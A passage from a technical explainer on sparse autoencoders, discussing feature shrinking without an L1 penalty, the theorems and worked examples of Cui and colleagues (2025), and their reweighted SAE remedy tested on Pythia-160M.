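| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Atom with cosine similarity 0.9 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Regression dilution, slope 0.78 | 3.9 on average | 1 | 5 |

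In the last two rows γ is 1, as it is for any SAE trained to convergence without a penalty. A value below 1 in a well-trained SAE therefore suggests that the penalty is the cause. The causes can also combine, since the penalty may have turned the atom away from the feature.

### Feature shrinking without a penalty

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "feature shrinking" and "feature vanishing" for an effect not caused by an L1 penalty. The theory assumes that each input is an exact weighted sum of independent, nonnegative features. The SAE has no penalty and no offsets, and its encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder. No two feature directions have a positive correlation. In the main theorem, overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons.

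According to the theorem, the best such SAE uses the true feature directions as its weights, but Cui and colleagues show that its activations can still be too small. In their first example, the features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions, so they largely cancel in the input. The SAE returns activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the squared error between the activations and the true strengths is 1.28.

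In their second example, three directions 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel, so the input is identical to one with strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and even a perfect sparse solver would return those values. The encoder causes only the further drop to 0.3, 0 and 0.

The theorem holds for opposite pairs, where the reconstruction is always perfect, but it fails for the triangle. Suppose each of the three features is independently 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The SAE reconstructs inputs with one active feature exactly and those with two at half their length. Both kinds are equally common, so stretching every reconstruction by 20% lowers the average squared error by a fifth. The true directions at their original length are therefore not optimal. The proof shows only that the errors average to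 zero, which does not guarantee that the squared error is at a minimum.

A second theorem shows that the SAE recovers the features exactly when they are so sparse that almost every active input contains only one, because features then can't cancel or interfere with each other. But Dorrell points out that d dimensions have room for at most 2d directions without positive correlations. This rules out a dictionary of 4,000 atoms in 512 dimensions, and also the 200 features in 20 dimensions that Cui and colleagues used in their simulations.

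Their remedy, the reweighted SAE, puts weights on the reconstruction error, whereas the adaptive lasso puts them on the penalty. Each entry of the input gets its own weight, with larger weights for entries that seem to mix fewer features. The regression counterpart is weighted least squares. On Pythia-160M, reweighting raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The SAEs in that test were TopK models without an L1 penalty, so the gain cannot have come from removing L1 shrinkage.
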